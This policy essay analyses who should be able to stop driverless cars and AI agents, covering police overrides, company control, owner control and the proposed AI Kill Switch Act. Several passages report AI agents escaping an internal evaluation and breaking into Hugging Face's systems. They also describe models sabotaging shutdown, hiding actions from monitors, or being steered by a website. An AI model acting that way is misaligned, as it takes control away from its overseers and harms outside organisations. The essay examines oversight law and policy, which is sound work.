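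OnStar's slowdowns have been rare. GM counted nearly 250 in the first five years, or about 50 a year (*OnStar Celebrates Five Years of Stolen Vehicle Slowdowns*, 2013), while US police conduct roughly 68,000 pursuits a year. The service covers only GM vehicles with a suitable paid plan, and it needs a mobile signal and GPS. It is also limited to stolen vehicles, so it can't stop a drunk driver or a fugitive in his own car. To prevent most pursuit deaths, police would need the power to stop those drivers too, and they are the least likely to consent to it.

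### Sweden after the Stockholm attack

In April 2017, a man hijacked a delivery truck and drove it down a pedestrian street in Stockholm, killing five people. Sweden then considered how to stop a vehicle used as a weapon, and the government asked the Swedish Transport Administration to explore geofencing with vehicle makers and cities. The trials that followed mostly kept vehicles to a set speed within a zone or switched hybrid vehicles to electric power there. They did not lead to a general power for police to stop trucks remotely.

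Unlike a police command, an automatic speed limit doesn't depend on anyone recognising this kind of attack in time. A truck that can't exceed walking pace on a pedestrian street is less deadly no matter who is driving it. But the limit works only on trucks that have the equipment, and a hijacker may be able to disable it.

### The wrong car, the wrong place and the wrong person

Police could stop the wrong car. Robotaxis in a fleet look almost identical, and an officer who mistypes one digit might halt a car on the other side of the city. Supporters can answer that a driverless car could flash its lights, as cars with OnStar already do, to confirm that the command will reach the car in front of the officer. But police would still stop an innocent driver if the owner reported the car stolen without realising that a relative had borrowed it.

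Even when police have identified the right car, stopping it remotely can be dangerous in the wrong place. After a thief led police on a 40-mile chase through Illinois in a stolen Camaro and OnStar stopped the car, TheBlaze ran the headline *Can't Just Shut It Off Anywhere* (2012). In a Maryland carjacking, officers chose to have OnStar slow the car on a bridge, where the suspect would have nowhere to run. That choice depended on officers who could see the road and had time to plan. An officer in a distant control room, as in the design ITS International described, might lack both the view and the time.

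This objection is weaker for automated cars than for ordinary ones, because police could order an automated car to pull over and let its software find a safe spot instead of cutting its power. The stop would be safer, but the officer would have less control, and the software might take longer than the officer would like or choose a poor place.

The people inside may not be suspects. A robotaxi passenger might not know the person police want, or might be fleeing someone who has falsely reported a crime. The scheme that locks a thief in the car would lock this passenger in too. Supporters can reply that a chase is even more dangerous for passengers. Of the people who died in pursuits between 1996 and 2015, 65% were in the pursued vehicle, though that figure includes the fleeing drivers. A gentle stop with the doors unlocked would be safer than a crash, but police would still need a lawful reason,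 and they may stop cars more often if doing so is easy. The Chronicle's reporters found that most of the fatal chases they studied began over minor matters such as a broken tail light.

One way to avoid the problem is to limit direct control to empty vehicles, as in the RAND panel's example of a badly parked car. Extending the on-board access in section 38751 to remote commands for empty cars would help the fire captain clear the hydrant and might stop Jaeger's car with the backpack. It would not help with pursuits, which always have a driver.

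## The case for leaving the decision to the company

In April 2022, a San Francisco police officer stopped a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The car waited, then drove off while the patrol car's lights were still flashing behind it. Cruise said its staff took control and stopped the car a little farther along the street. According to *Autonomous vehicle developers provide a look at law enforcement interaction* (Quimby, 2022), it was still unclear nearly eight months later why the car had left.

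The officer had the authority to stop the car, but only Cruise was able to do it. Supporters of company control would transfer that authority to the company. A fire captain or police officer could still call, but the company would treat the call as a report from the scene and decide whether the car should stop, move or carry on.

Supporters of company control argue mainly that the company has better information. It can tell whether a sensor has failed and whether the same fault is about to stop many other cars. It also knows which manoeuvres its software can perform, so it may be able to send a car around the corner instead of stopping it in a traffic lane.

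Company control also requires vetting far fewer people than the hundreds of thousands of police users Libicki worried about. But an intruder who gets into the company's systems may reach the whole fleet.

A company also has a lot to lose if it decides badly. Cruise lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a driver, as the Assembly Committee on Transportation noted. But the events behind that penalty weaken the argument about information. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. The car stopped, and then its software pulled it toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. Anyone standing on the sidewalk could have seen that she was under the car, but the software didn't detect it. Penalties also work only if regulators find out what happened, and California's DMV said Cruise had not at first shown it the footage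 of the dragging, though Cruise disputed this.

### What remote staff can make a robotaxi do

Waymo defends its system of remote advice partly by citing the speed of its connections and its vetting of assistants. It says the median one-way delay between car and assistant is about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad. Every assistant must have a driver's license and pass criminal background checks and drug tests. Some work in the Philippines, 8,500 miles away, which has worried members of Congress (Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026)).

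Because the car's software can reject an assistant's advice, the final decision rests with the engineers who chose months earlier what the software would refuse. This protects passengers from a careless assistant or a hacker. It is less helpful to a fire captain whose request the software classes as unsafe, because the captain can't speak to the engineers. In California, advice that a car may ignore probably doesn't satisfy section 38751.

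Zoox's remote staff work in a similar way, using a system the company calls TeleGuidance. An operator can send the vehicle a new path around an obstacle, but the software still steers and brakes. If the vehicle doesn't follow the new path, someone probably has to push or tow it, because it has no steering wheel.

The companies prepare for such encounters by training responders and publishing instructions. Waymo has an emergency response guide and a police protocol, and says it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person at over 150 agencies. In 2022, truck developers described their own plans to Quimby. Embark put a display on the outside of its trucks to tell officers when it was safe to approach. TuSimple said that when one of its trucks detected a police vehicle at the roadside, it passed the location to its other trucks on the same route. A company can thus warn a truck that is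 still ten miles away, which an officer has no way to do.

Sometimes, though, the company needs the police to move its car. In a 911 recording that TechCrunch obtained through a public records request, a Waymo employee explained that the Highway Patrol had turned all the traffic around but "unfortunately our car is not able to turn around". Waymo understood the car's state but couldn't move it, so the employee wanted the officers to drive it away. Even where the company decides, someone at the scene may have to carry out the decision, and how quickly companies respond is a separate problem.

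### Stopping an agent that a company hosts

AI companies already claim broad powers to cut off their users. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use let it suspend an account if the user breaks its rules, if the law requires it, or if the use could harm OpenAI or anyone else. A user who thinks the suspension was a mistake can appeal, but the appeal goes to OpenAI.

Companies can also intervene in a single task. Anthropic's commercial version of Claude, its family of AI models, has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. For the shopping agent, this is better than an immediate shutdown ordered by an outside official, because a company that hosts the agent can first check whether it has paid for the groceries, which the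 official can't do.

However, the company doesn't always know what its agents are doing. OpenAI, for example, was slow to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face intrusion. A company also can't always stop a model that runs on someone else's machines. Anthropic withdrew its two hosted models within hours in June 2026 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but it has no such control over the models it supplies for the Pentagon's own systems.

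The ability to shut down a model is of limited use if the model works around the attempt. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had already promised systems that would be subordinate and controllable (Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*). In September 2026 Microsoft turned that aim into a draft code of conduct for its models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code puts human control ahead of finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and if it can't do a job within the rules, it must let the job fail. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether models will comply.

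Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a related argument in October, comparing an advanced model to a powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. He said that an authorised person must always be able to stop the model partway through a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). But he was advising companies in general, so the authorised person could work for the grocery chain that uses the shopping agent rather than the developer that trained the model. "Leave it to the company" is a less definite answer for agents than for robotaxis, because one company often builds the model and another deploys it.

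### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A company that can stop its product in an emergency may also be able to stop it for its own reasons when there is no emergency. The Pentagon made this objection to Anthropic in 2026, and the dispute led to two rulings that reached different conclusions.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's contracts with its suppliers included Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model.

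In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and AI surveillance, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first and that existing law had not anticipated the second. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later described a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If his account is right, a commander who needed an exception in the middle of an operation would have had to wait for a private company's permission.

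The distrust grew when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

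On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes and ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days. Later that month, the district court temporarily blocked the measures and noted that no domestic company had ever received such a label.

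### The August and September rulings

On August 27, 2026, District Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation, which had been made under section 3252, a 2010 procurement law. The section covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and failed to consider milder measures, such as no longer buying Claude.

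Her findings on override capability matter most here. In a March 17 declaration, Michael thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. But Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The deployed model doesn't change, and to replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. In the next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the danger that a new version might contain something harmful.

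The other designation relied on a 2018 law with a wider definition, under which the risk can come from "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld this designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. But in the one such incident that Lin's order describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

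The majority accepted that Anthropic might have good motives but held that they were irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also mattered little whether Anthropic had a kill switch, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape how each of them behaved. Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, when he said that AI would be totally different in three months (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). The majority left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks (Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026)).

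Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", should mean something deceptive, and that Congress had not meant to punish a contractor for openly enforcing its own terms. Her reading seems more natural, because on the majority's view almost any supplier that updates its software and disagrees with the Pentagon could qualify. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors. Thayer (2026), by contrast, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had underrated how much uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

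The rulings don't formally conflict, because they apply different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, but in November the appeals ruling still stood.

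However the full court rules on the statute, the majority was right that a company can control a product through its next update, even if it can't change the version in use today. Companies that run robotaxis and consumer agents can usually control both. Their customers are also in a weaker position than the Pentagon, which can test each version and write its own contracts. But Lin's finding of retaliation is a reason to be wary of letting the government take the decision away from the company, because it may use that power to punish a critic.

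### Buses in Norway

Vehicle makers can keep the same kind of power over vehicles they have already sold. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, examined the electronics of two electric buses, one from the Chinese maker Yutong and one from the Dutch maker VDL, in a mine where no outside signals could reach them. Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, including access to the systems that control the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but not drive it. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely. Ruter did not report any misuse of Yutong's access, and Yutong said that it followed the law wherever its buses ran.

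The US Commerce Department had acted on a similar fear in January 2025. Its rule on connected vehicles bars the sale of cars with Chinese- or Russian-linked software for communications or automated driving from model year 2027, and extends to communications hardware from model year 2030. It covers only vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, so it would not have kept out a city bus. Because the rule restricts suppliers by their links to China or Russia and does not limit what a supplier can do to the car, an American manufacturer can keep remote access as deep as Yutong's.

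Ruter's precautions would work against a maker from any country. It planned to demand stronger security in future purchases and to delay incoming signals so that its staff could inspect an update before it reached the bus. Like the Pentagon's testing of new Claude models, this inspection lets the company improve its product without changing it unnoticed. But a person who buys a single driverless car lacks the engineers and bargaining power to take such precautions.

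## The case for giving owners and users the last word

A private buyer who can't inspect a driverless car's updates can still ask for the last word over what the car does. On the street with the fire, the resident pulling out of the garage in a self-driving car could then leave by whichever end looked safer. Neither the fire captain nor the manufacturer could override that choice.

Supporters of owner and user control argue that a machine should obey the person who owns it or for whom it acts. They also argue, on security grounds, that others will sooner or later use any control built for one outsider. They conclude that outside overrides should not exist. A milder version of this position allows such overrides with the owner's consent or a court order.

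### Obedience to the owner

In *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2012) described modern cars as "computers we put our bodies in". A person who loses control of their car can be taken somewhere they didn't choose or killed, which is worse than the lost files that might follow from losing control of a laptop.

Three years later, in *if you think self driving cars have a trolley problem* (2015), Doctorow discussed whether a car should sacrifice its passenger to save other people. He asked how a manufacturer would stop owners from rewriting a program that might kill them. The manufacturer would have to lock them out of the software, and Doctorow thinks such locks always fail. People in Britain unlocked their mobile phones with downloaded software or at illegal shops until 2002, when the telecoms regulator made clear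 that unlocking was legal. After that, they could go to a newsagent or a dry cleaner. He concluded that a ban mainly ensures that people change their devices without professional help.

Ownership is an awkward basis for this authority, though, because the owner and the user may be different people. Doctorow asked in a 2012 talk what owners owe to users. A robotaxi usually belongs to the company, so a rule that machines obey their owners supports company control and gives the passenger none. The user of a hosted shopping agent owns neither the model nor the server, so their claim has to rest on the agent acting for them, as a broker acts for a client. That basis would also limit the user's authority, because a broker must refuse a client's illegal instructions.

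### Car loans and stolen phones

Libicki's worry about hackers is one reason to accept the security premise. Techdirt's *Should Police Have The Right To Take Control Of Self-Driving Cars?* (2015) raised the same concern and predicted that police access would expand surveillance. According to The Truth About Cars' *Should Police Have the Ability to Track and Disable Self-driving Vehicles?* (2018), many participants at a US Transportation Department meeting in March 2018 thought a massive cyberattack on autonomous vehicles was inevitable. Police officials at the meeting wanted to reroute cars as well as stop them, so the proposed uses were already expanding before anyone had built the control.

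Car loans provide better evidence, because the control already exists. Some lenders install starter-interrupt devices in the cars of customers with poor credit, which can keep the engine from starting after a missed payment. In 2010 a former employee of a Texas dealership got into the dealership's system and disabled more than 100 customers' cars. The case appears in *Comments on Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a joint submission by the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the privacy group EPIC.

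Devices that let lenders disable cars remotely can do harm even when used as intended. In 2014 Michael Corkery and Jessica Silver-Greenberg reported in The New York Times that about two million American cars had one. They described a mother in Las Vegas who was behind on her loan and couldn't start her van to take her feverish daughter to an emergency room. California requires dealers who lend to their own customers to warn a buyer before disabling a car, and to let the buyer start it in an emergency for at least 24 hours after it is disabled.

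Borrowers consent to these devices, but often because they can't get the car otherwise. A carmaker could similarly require buyers to agree to police overrides in its terms of sale. Requiring the owner's consent is therefore a weak safeguard unless the owner can refuse and still buy the car.

California gave phone owners control of the kill switch in SB 962, a 2014 law against smartphone theft. Smartphones made from July 2015 and sold in the state must let the owner disable them remotely. The phone offers this feature during setup, but the owner can decline it. An owner who recovers a disabled phone can restore it. A government agency generally needs a court order before using the feature to cut off service. If there is immediate danger of death or serious injury and no time to reach a judge, officials may act first but must then promptly apply to a court. Legislators wrote that procedure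 in 2013, after San Francisco's BART transit system cut mobile service in its stations to disrupt a protest.

The phone law is a good model for the milder version of the argument. Applied to cars, it would let the fire captain clear the street at once and explain the order to a judge later. But the resident in the garage would have only a right to review, which gives them less control than the last word would.

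### Section 24220 and the "kill switch"

Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law is the federal measure Americans most often call a kill switch. Its text does not give the government power to disable vehicles remotely, though the Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile 'Kill Switch' Mandate* (2026) describes it as doing so.

Section 24220 directs NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, to require new passenger vehicles to have technology that detects impaired drivers. According to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, the technology may monitor how someone drives, measure their blood alcohol, or both. It must work "passively", which NHTSA interprets as requiring no direct action by the people in the car. When it detects impairment or alcohol above the legal limit, it must "prevent or limit motor vehicle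 operation". This isn't an override in the sense that a geofence order or an OnStar slowdown is, because the technology follows a rule set in advance and nobody outside the car sends an instruction.

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026), which campaigned for the law, points out that it doesn't authorize remote shutdown, vehicle tracking or police access to data. MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) rejects any technology that would give the government access. But leaving these powers out of the law doesn't prohibit them. The ACLU's Jay Stanley warned soon after the law passed that Congress had left the Transportation Department wide latitude, which could lead to a privacy disaster.

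ACLU, EFF and EPIC asked NHTSA to close this gap through engineering. They wanted the system to keep as little data as possible and to be unable to send any of it out of the car, just as good smartphones store fingerprints but can't release them. They also wanted it to have no link to the car's internet-connected computers, and they wanted anyone with the expertise to be able to inspect its software. They wrote that a self-contained system would be "merely" part of the operation of the vehicle, not the "arm of the state".

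The EFF, a leading defender of people's control over their own devices, was willing to accept a car that refuses a drunk owner, but it objected to outsiders taking control of the car. This position is easier to defend than the claim that a machine must always obey, and it allows quite strict rules about what a car will do.

NHTSA has not yet written the rule. The original deadline was November 2024, and the law allows an extension to November 15, 2027, as Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (2026) explains. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. In February 2026 it told Congress that it knew of no product on sale that detected drunk drivers both passively and accurately. Stopping a moving car safely is also an unsolved problem, because a halt in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

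NHTSA warned that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could produce millions to tens of millions of errors a year. The agency's own figures suggest the total could be higher. Americans take about 227 billion car trips a year, so a system that wrongly blocked one sober trip in a thousand would block about 227 million. That is far more than the number of drunk trips it could prevent, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. Errors would probably cluster among drivers near the legal limit, so the real total may be lower. These errors have to be weighed against the lives the technology could save. Drunk-driving crashes killed 11,904 people in 2024, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that the technology could eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year.

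Opponents in Congress have repeatedly tried to block or repeal the mandate. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Thomas Massie to block it. Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House* (2026) reports that 57 Republicans joined 211 Democrats in voting no. Two amendments proposed in the spring, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (Roy, 2026) and *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (Burlison, 2026), would each repeal the mandate.

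Opponents did better in committee. In June, the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to prevent NHTSA from implementing the section while keeping money for research, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing and Urban Development* (2026). It then approved the whole funding bill 34 to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026). This didn't change the law, because the bill still had to pass both houses. In July, Representative Scott Perry was pushing a separate repeal bill over privacy and cost, McGreevy (2026) reported in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* In late October, NHTSA still had not formally proposed a rule, according to Fix (2026) in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, so no carmaker had to install anything yet.

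### A private car under section 38751

California's section 38751 does involve outside orders, but it may not apply to the resident's car. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it covers only manufacturers of vehicles that "operate without a human operator physically present in the vehicle". Section 38750 defines an operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, the person who causes the autonomous technology to engage. A resident who gets into the back seat and starts the trip is therefore an operator who is physically present. On this reading, section 38751 doesn't apply to that trip, even though nobody is driving, but it does apply if the resident sends the car out empty to collect a child from school.

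The other reading treats the phrase as describing a type of manufacturer. A company that sells cars able to run empty would then have to meet the section's duties whether or not the owner was on board. This would suit the fire captain, who can't be expected to find out who started the trip before ordering a street cleared. It would also put private cars under constant surveillance, since the manufacturer must "continuously monitor the status of each autonomous vehicle on a public road". The duties to run a telephone line and fit a voice device apply to a manufacturer "operating" a vehicle under a permit, which is an odd way to describe a company that has sold the car.

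The narrower reading seems closer to the text. Even under the broader one, the official's order goes to the manufacturer, and the section gives the owner no right to refuse it or even to be told about it.

### Who may stop an AI system under EU law

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not clearly give this power to users. Perez notes that the requirement rarely comes with enough detail to settle who may stop the system, when they may do it and what counts as a safe state.

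Article 26 requires the deployer, the person or organization using the system under its own authority, to assign competent people to oversee it. Under Article 26(5), a deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the national regulator. The deployer can therefore stop the system but has no right to keep it running, so it does not have the last word.

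Neither article helps the resident with the shopping agent. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, though the grocery chain would be a deployer if it used an AI system to choose its staff. "High-risk" mainly covers uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or running critical infrastructure, and the list doesn't include buying groceries. The resident's car also falls outside Article 14, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle-safety rules. The two articles may also take effect late for the systems they do cover, since the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the original date for most listed uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

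### Harm to other people

The main difficulty for owner control is that a car can kill someone who never agreed to its owner's choices. ACLU, EFF and EPIC conceded that this justifies heavy regulation of vehicles on public roads, and Doctorow acknowledged the strength of the point. Schneier (2015), a security technologist, thought in *Cory Doctorow on Software Security and the Internet of Things* that society would want some systems that their owners can't alter. But he also thought that the known way of locking them doesn't work and creates new security holes, and he had no solution to offer.

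Doctorow replies that if self-driving cars are safe only when nobody can reconfigure them without the manufacturer's approval, "then they will never be safe". Digitopoly's *Who should control your car's software* (2015) took this to mean that any restriction on owners whose incentives differ from society's is futile. That goes too far, because most people never modify their car's software, and a fire captain is much better off if nine cars in ten respond to an order than if none do.

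A better argument, from the joint submission, is that drivers who distrust a safety system will disable it. Some Tesla owners have already hung weights on their steering wheels to drive hands-free. Owners' trust therefore contributes to safety, and a design that outsiders cannot access may save more lives than a more powerful one that people sabotage.

A reader of Schneier's blog suggested letting owners reprogram their cars and holding a trial if the altered software kills someone. Liability would deter some owners, but it would do little to help the captain, who needs to use the hydrant immediately.

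The most promising reply is to program the car to follow officials' signals as it drives. Human drivers have to pull over for a siren and follow an officer's hand signals, which requires no remote access to their cars. Several readers of Techdirt's article argued in 2015 that a self-driving car that did the same would make a police kill switch unnecessary. One of them also noted that an impostor could buy police lights. The captain could wave the resident's car back into the garage if the software understood the gesture, but could not turn away a car still around the corner.

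People put at risk by a software agent can sometimes protect themselves without controlling it. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents by defending its own systems, and a delivery firm can refuse a booking from the resident's shopping agent. A pedestrian has no comparable protection against a car, so the case for giving users the last word is stronger for agents than for vehicles, as long as the people affected notice what the agent is doing and can block it.

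## The case for national shutdown powers over AI systems

Supporters of national shutdown powers want a government to be able to order a developer to switch off a model. Hugging Face had the staff and software to shut out OpenAI's agents, but a small hospital or a town's water company may not. If one model attacked hundreds of such places at once, defending each separately would be a slow way to stop it.

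Supporters of national shutdown powers argue that courts and companies may both be too slow. A judge usually hears from both sides before ordering a company to shut down a system, and an agent can do a lot of damage in the meantime. The company could act sooner, but a shutdown costs it money and amounts to admitting that its product has gone wrong. And if one developer withdraws a dangerous model, another can release something similar, whereas a law applies to both.

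Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill along these lines on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In their announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their own systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to brakes, which let cars go fast, and predicts that developers who have them will win customers. If he is right, most developers have a commercial reason to build the controls even without a law, and the law matters mainly for those who would neglect them.

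The announcement also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll is weaker evidence that voters support letting a cabinet secretary decide when to use it.

Perez offers some evidence on whether technical means or legal authority is more often missing. Two language models classified about 1,400 incidents of AI harm for his article, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, incidents involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving informational or economic harm mostly lacked legal authority. The bill would require a working off switch and create a new official with the right to order its use. The classification is rough, but it suggests that for agents the switch may matter more than the official.

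### What H.R. 9917 would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. Congress, 2026) applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. Regular updates would be necessary because computing tends to get cheaper, and an old model could drop below $100 million at current prices without becoming safer.

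The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users and shut the system down. The company would also have to be able to suspend any account that it or the Secretary identifies as risking an incident or a breach of the law or the company's terms. Like California's section 38751, the bill requires this ability but does not explicitly require the company to use it whenever an official names an account.

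The Secretary's power to give orders depends on a "covered incident", which can be any of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
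- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Once the Secretary determines that such an incident has occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and records of its operation. This gives investigators evidence and lets the company restore the model if the order turns out to be a mistake. The company must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance by audit, inspection or other means.

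Suppose the Secretary issues a shutdown order at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, but the petition does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that petitions at the deadline could therefore be offline for a week before the Secretary answers or the petition is refused by default.

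The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill doesn't require the company to wait for the Secretary's decision, and it doesn't prevent the judges from suspending the order, so a company with a strong case would probably go to court at once. But the same court let the executive balance the risks in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and it might defer again. The bill sets no maximum duration for an order and no conditions for lifting it.

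A company that violates the rules on orders faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. The $20 million maximum is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold. But a developer with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more than $20 million a day, so the largest companies could afford to defy an order for a while.

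The bill also exempts a "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, a company whose off switch fails during an emergency has committed no violation if it repairs the switch within that time. The sponsors presumably meant to spare companies fines for small faults, but they should have made an exception for failures to carry out an order.

### An order only after an incident

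The Secretary could order a shutdown only after a covered incident had occurred, even if CISA learned that a widely used agent was likely to attack the power grid next week. One supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in a passage on which technical capabilities the Secretary should consider requiring, and that passage does not extend the power to give orders.

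This restriction is less severe than it sounds, because three of the four kinds of incident don't require any damage. If a model hides its actions from a monitor, the Secretary can act before anyone gets hurt. The definition of a loss of control might even include trivial failures. If a website tricks the resident's shopping agent into buying 40 jars of olives, the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody at the company intended. The bill's examples, such as disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, are more serious, but they don't limit the definition. The proportionality requirement should prevent a national shutdown over such a purchase, though the Secretary is the first judge of what is proportionate.

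The bill is weaker against dangers that come from a model's users. Lieu's office presents it as an answer to the Commerce Department's June restrictions on Anthropic's models. Those restrictions followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past one model's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Finding a weakness is not in itself a covered incident, so the Secretary probably could not have used H.R. 9917 in June. Congress could add credible risk as a ground for an order, but this would also make it easier for a government to shut down a model on a pretext.

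Even after an incident, the Secretary may find out late because the company has 15 days to report it. That is far too long if the aim is to stop harms that happen faster than courts can act.

### Whether an escape from a test would count

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers red-team their systems by deliberately provoking bad behaviour, so that they find it before their customers do. Without an exclusion, they would have to report each instance they found to the government. But OpenAI stated that the Hugging Face incident happened during an internal evaluation, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill may therefore not cover the event that prompted it.

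The best argument that an escape counts is that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and agents that have reached the open internet and are breaking into another company's systems are no longer in one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Since the bill treats red-teaming as structured testing that meets further conditions, including a controlled environment, some structured testing can presumably take place outside one. A company could argue that the exclusion applied because its evaluation was still running when the agents escaped.

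The first reading makes more sense, because there is little reason to protect a test once it is harming outsiders. But the Secretary would then have to show that the company and its system were covered. Roll Call reported that one of the models involved had not yet been released. That model seems to fail two of the bill's conditions, because the company was not offering it to others and had earned nothing from it.

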